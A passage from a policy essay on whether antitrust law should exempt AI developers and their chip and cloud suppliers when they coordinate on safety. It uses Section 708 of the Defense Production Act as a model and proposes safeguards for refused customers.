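3. The official in charge certifies that the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose.
4. The Justice Department and the FTC monitor the agreement, which expires after five years unless the government renews it.

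A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense to federal and state antitrust suits. The company must prove that it complied, and it loses the defense if the plaintiff shows that the company acted to violate the antitrust laws. Section 708 also provides a defense to breach-of-contract claims for actions during an emergency, but the Schiff-Banks bill does not.

The FTC gives the example of an agreement to make ships available to the military. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) explains that "national defense" also includes responding to emergencies such as COVID-19, when the government used section 708 for medical supplies.

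The Pentagon wants to use it again. On June 11, 2026, President Trump made the required finding in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Michael Cadenazzi, an assistant secretary of defense, said voluntary agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

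Under a similar law for AI, companies would discuss a refusal in a meeting with an official present, rather than by phone with the chipmaker's sales manager. The refused lab would learn of the proposed refusal from a public notice and could object before it took effect. The Attorney General would have to consider whether outside testing or compute reports would be enough instead. By contrast, the Schiff-Banks bill keeps companies' notices secret and requires no approval.

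Section 708 fits AI safety poorly because Congress wrote it for preparedness and to expand supply, not to hold an industry back. In *The Defense Production Act*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used the act to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". An AI statute should therefore copy Section 708's procedure but specify the dangers that justify using it.

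Supervision also depends on who is in office. The Trump administration would be unlikely to approve a slowdown. It dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360. A later administration might be too willing to approve one and cut off a developer for political reasons. Officials can already act against a single developer without agreement among suppliers. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, Just Security reports.

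An article listed by ProMarket argues that states could facilitate a slowdown without the federal government. Antitrust law allows private conduct that a state clearly authorizes and actively supervises, but California would have trouble supervising a chip sale in Texas.

### Guidance or a statute

Most published positions concern whether companies need a statute or only guidance, and contain little about suppliers. Most experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred guidance to an exemption, and none mentioned chipmakers or cloud providers in their published answers. One thought a standards body could do the safety work under existing law, and another wanted the government to regulate AI before release instead.

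The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, asked the agencies for a safe harbor covering both AI security and safety problems such as hallucinations. It hopes industry cooperation will limit the need for heavier regulation. Its comment mentions cloud companies only as partners in Project Glasswing.

Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel now at the Mercatus Center, does discuss suppliers in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026). He wants safe harbors for companies that jointly build data centers or secure electricity for them, but not for "exclusionary access rules lacking technical or investment-based justification". The safe harbors would probably not cover a refusal to supply based on safety-pact membership, so his proposal helps suppliers add capacity but not withhold it.

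Other comments suggest that guidance would do little for the largest suppliers. The research center ICLE wants to restore the safe harbor for companies with a combined market share of up to 20 percent, which a dominant chipmaker would exceed. The relayed terms have both horizontal and vertical elements, and such agreements may fall under the per se rule, according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ*. Existing guidance on group boycotts remains underdeveloped, according to Yun (2026) in *The Fine Line Between Collaboration and Collusion*, so the companies in the refused lab's case would also have little to rely on.

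Guidance is most useful for the neutral audit and the deployers' abuse list, because companies can describe both in full before they start. The Justice Department publishes its review letters, so customers can see what the companies promised.

The Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, considers guidance a good first step but wants a statute because guidance does not bind states or private plaintiffs. Its Just Security article points out that the agencies issued guidance on sharing cyber threats in April 2014, but enough uncertainty remained that Congress passed a law 20 months later. The article discusses protection for large and small developers, but not how a chipmaker or cloud provider might use it.

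They also argue that the bill's safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. This argument is more convincing when a developer warns about a stolen model than when a supplier refuses a customer, because a supplier can be sincere about safety and still ruin a competitor.

The institute's own 2025 draft, which Felstead quotes, would have exempted only the exchange of information or assistance. The Schiff-Banks bill's clause on delays might protect a joint refusal to supply chips. Returning to the draft's narrower scope would preserve most of what cloud providers and deployers need to share warnings, but developers could no longer use the exemption for a pause.

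Felstead limited that 2025 paper to "direct lab–lab collaboration" and mentioned TSMC, ASML and Nvidia only as signs of concentration. In June 2026, Felstead opposed a "general dispensation" from antitrust law for AI labs and called for a narrow mechanism with conditions. Felstead's point that obeying a legal mandate is not a conspiracy also applies to suppliers, and it supports a supervised exemption.

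Hanley and Rao call the exemption request a ruse by "Big AI", but they also propose a structure for safety talks to use until the federal government takes the lead. They seem to object more to immunity than to the talks. If they are right to distrust the developers, Congress should be at least as wary of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which could gain protection both as developers and as suppliers.

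### Protecting a supplier's customers

A law that covers suppliers needs safeguards that a developer-only law does not. Cloud employees who screen customers should not discuss those customers with the company's own model team or with any developer the company partly owns. Congress could extend the Schiff-Banks bill's internal controls to what a cloud provider learns from its customers' orders, and require an outside auditor to check who opened those records. That would prevent leaks, but Google would still have an incentive to hold back a competitor of Gemini, so someone outside the company should review refusals to serve customers.

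Appeals have to be quick. Suppose a supplier must keep serving a developer while an independent panel takes ten days to decide. In that time, a developer with 32,000 chips would complete about 11 percent of a 90-day training run, which is unlikely to produce a dangerous model. If the supplier could cut off access before the panel decided, an innocent developer would lose those ten days. Congress could let suppliers cut off service immediately for urgent threats, such as evidence that a customer is building a weapon.

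The law could guarantee supply to small customers, for example by barring suppliers from using a safety agreement as a reason to refuse anyone who wants 3,200 chips or fewer. With 3,200 chips, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two and a half years. But a developer that got 3,200 chips from each of four clouds could finish in about seven and a half months, so the limit should apply to a customer's total across all suppliers. During a shortage, the law could guarantee small customers only an equal place in the queue.

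Finally, the exemption should expire. The Schiff-Banks bill has no expiry date, although the 2015 cyber law whose definitions it borrows does. A stopgap preserves that law's protections only until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

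Short extensions make it hard for companies to plan, but a permanent exemption could outlast the conditions that justified it. Congress could protect the sharing of warnings for ten years and limits on supply for two. It should also keep protecting what companies did before the expiry date, or they may stop cooperating months in advance.
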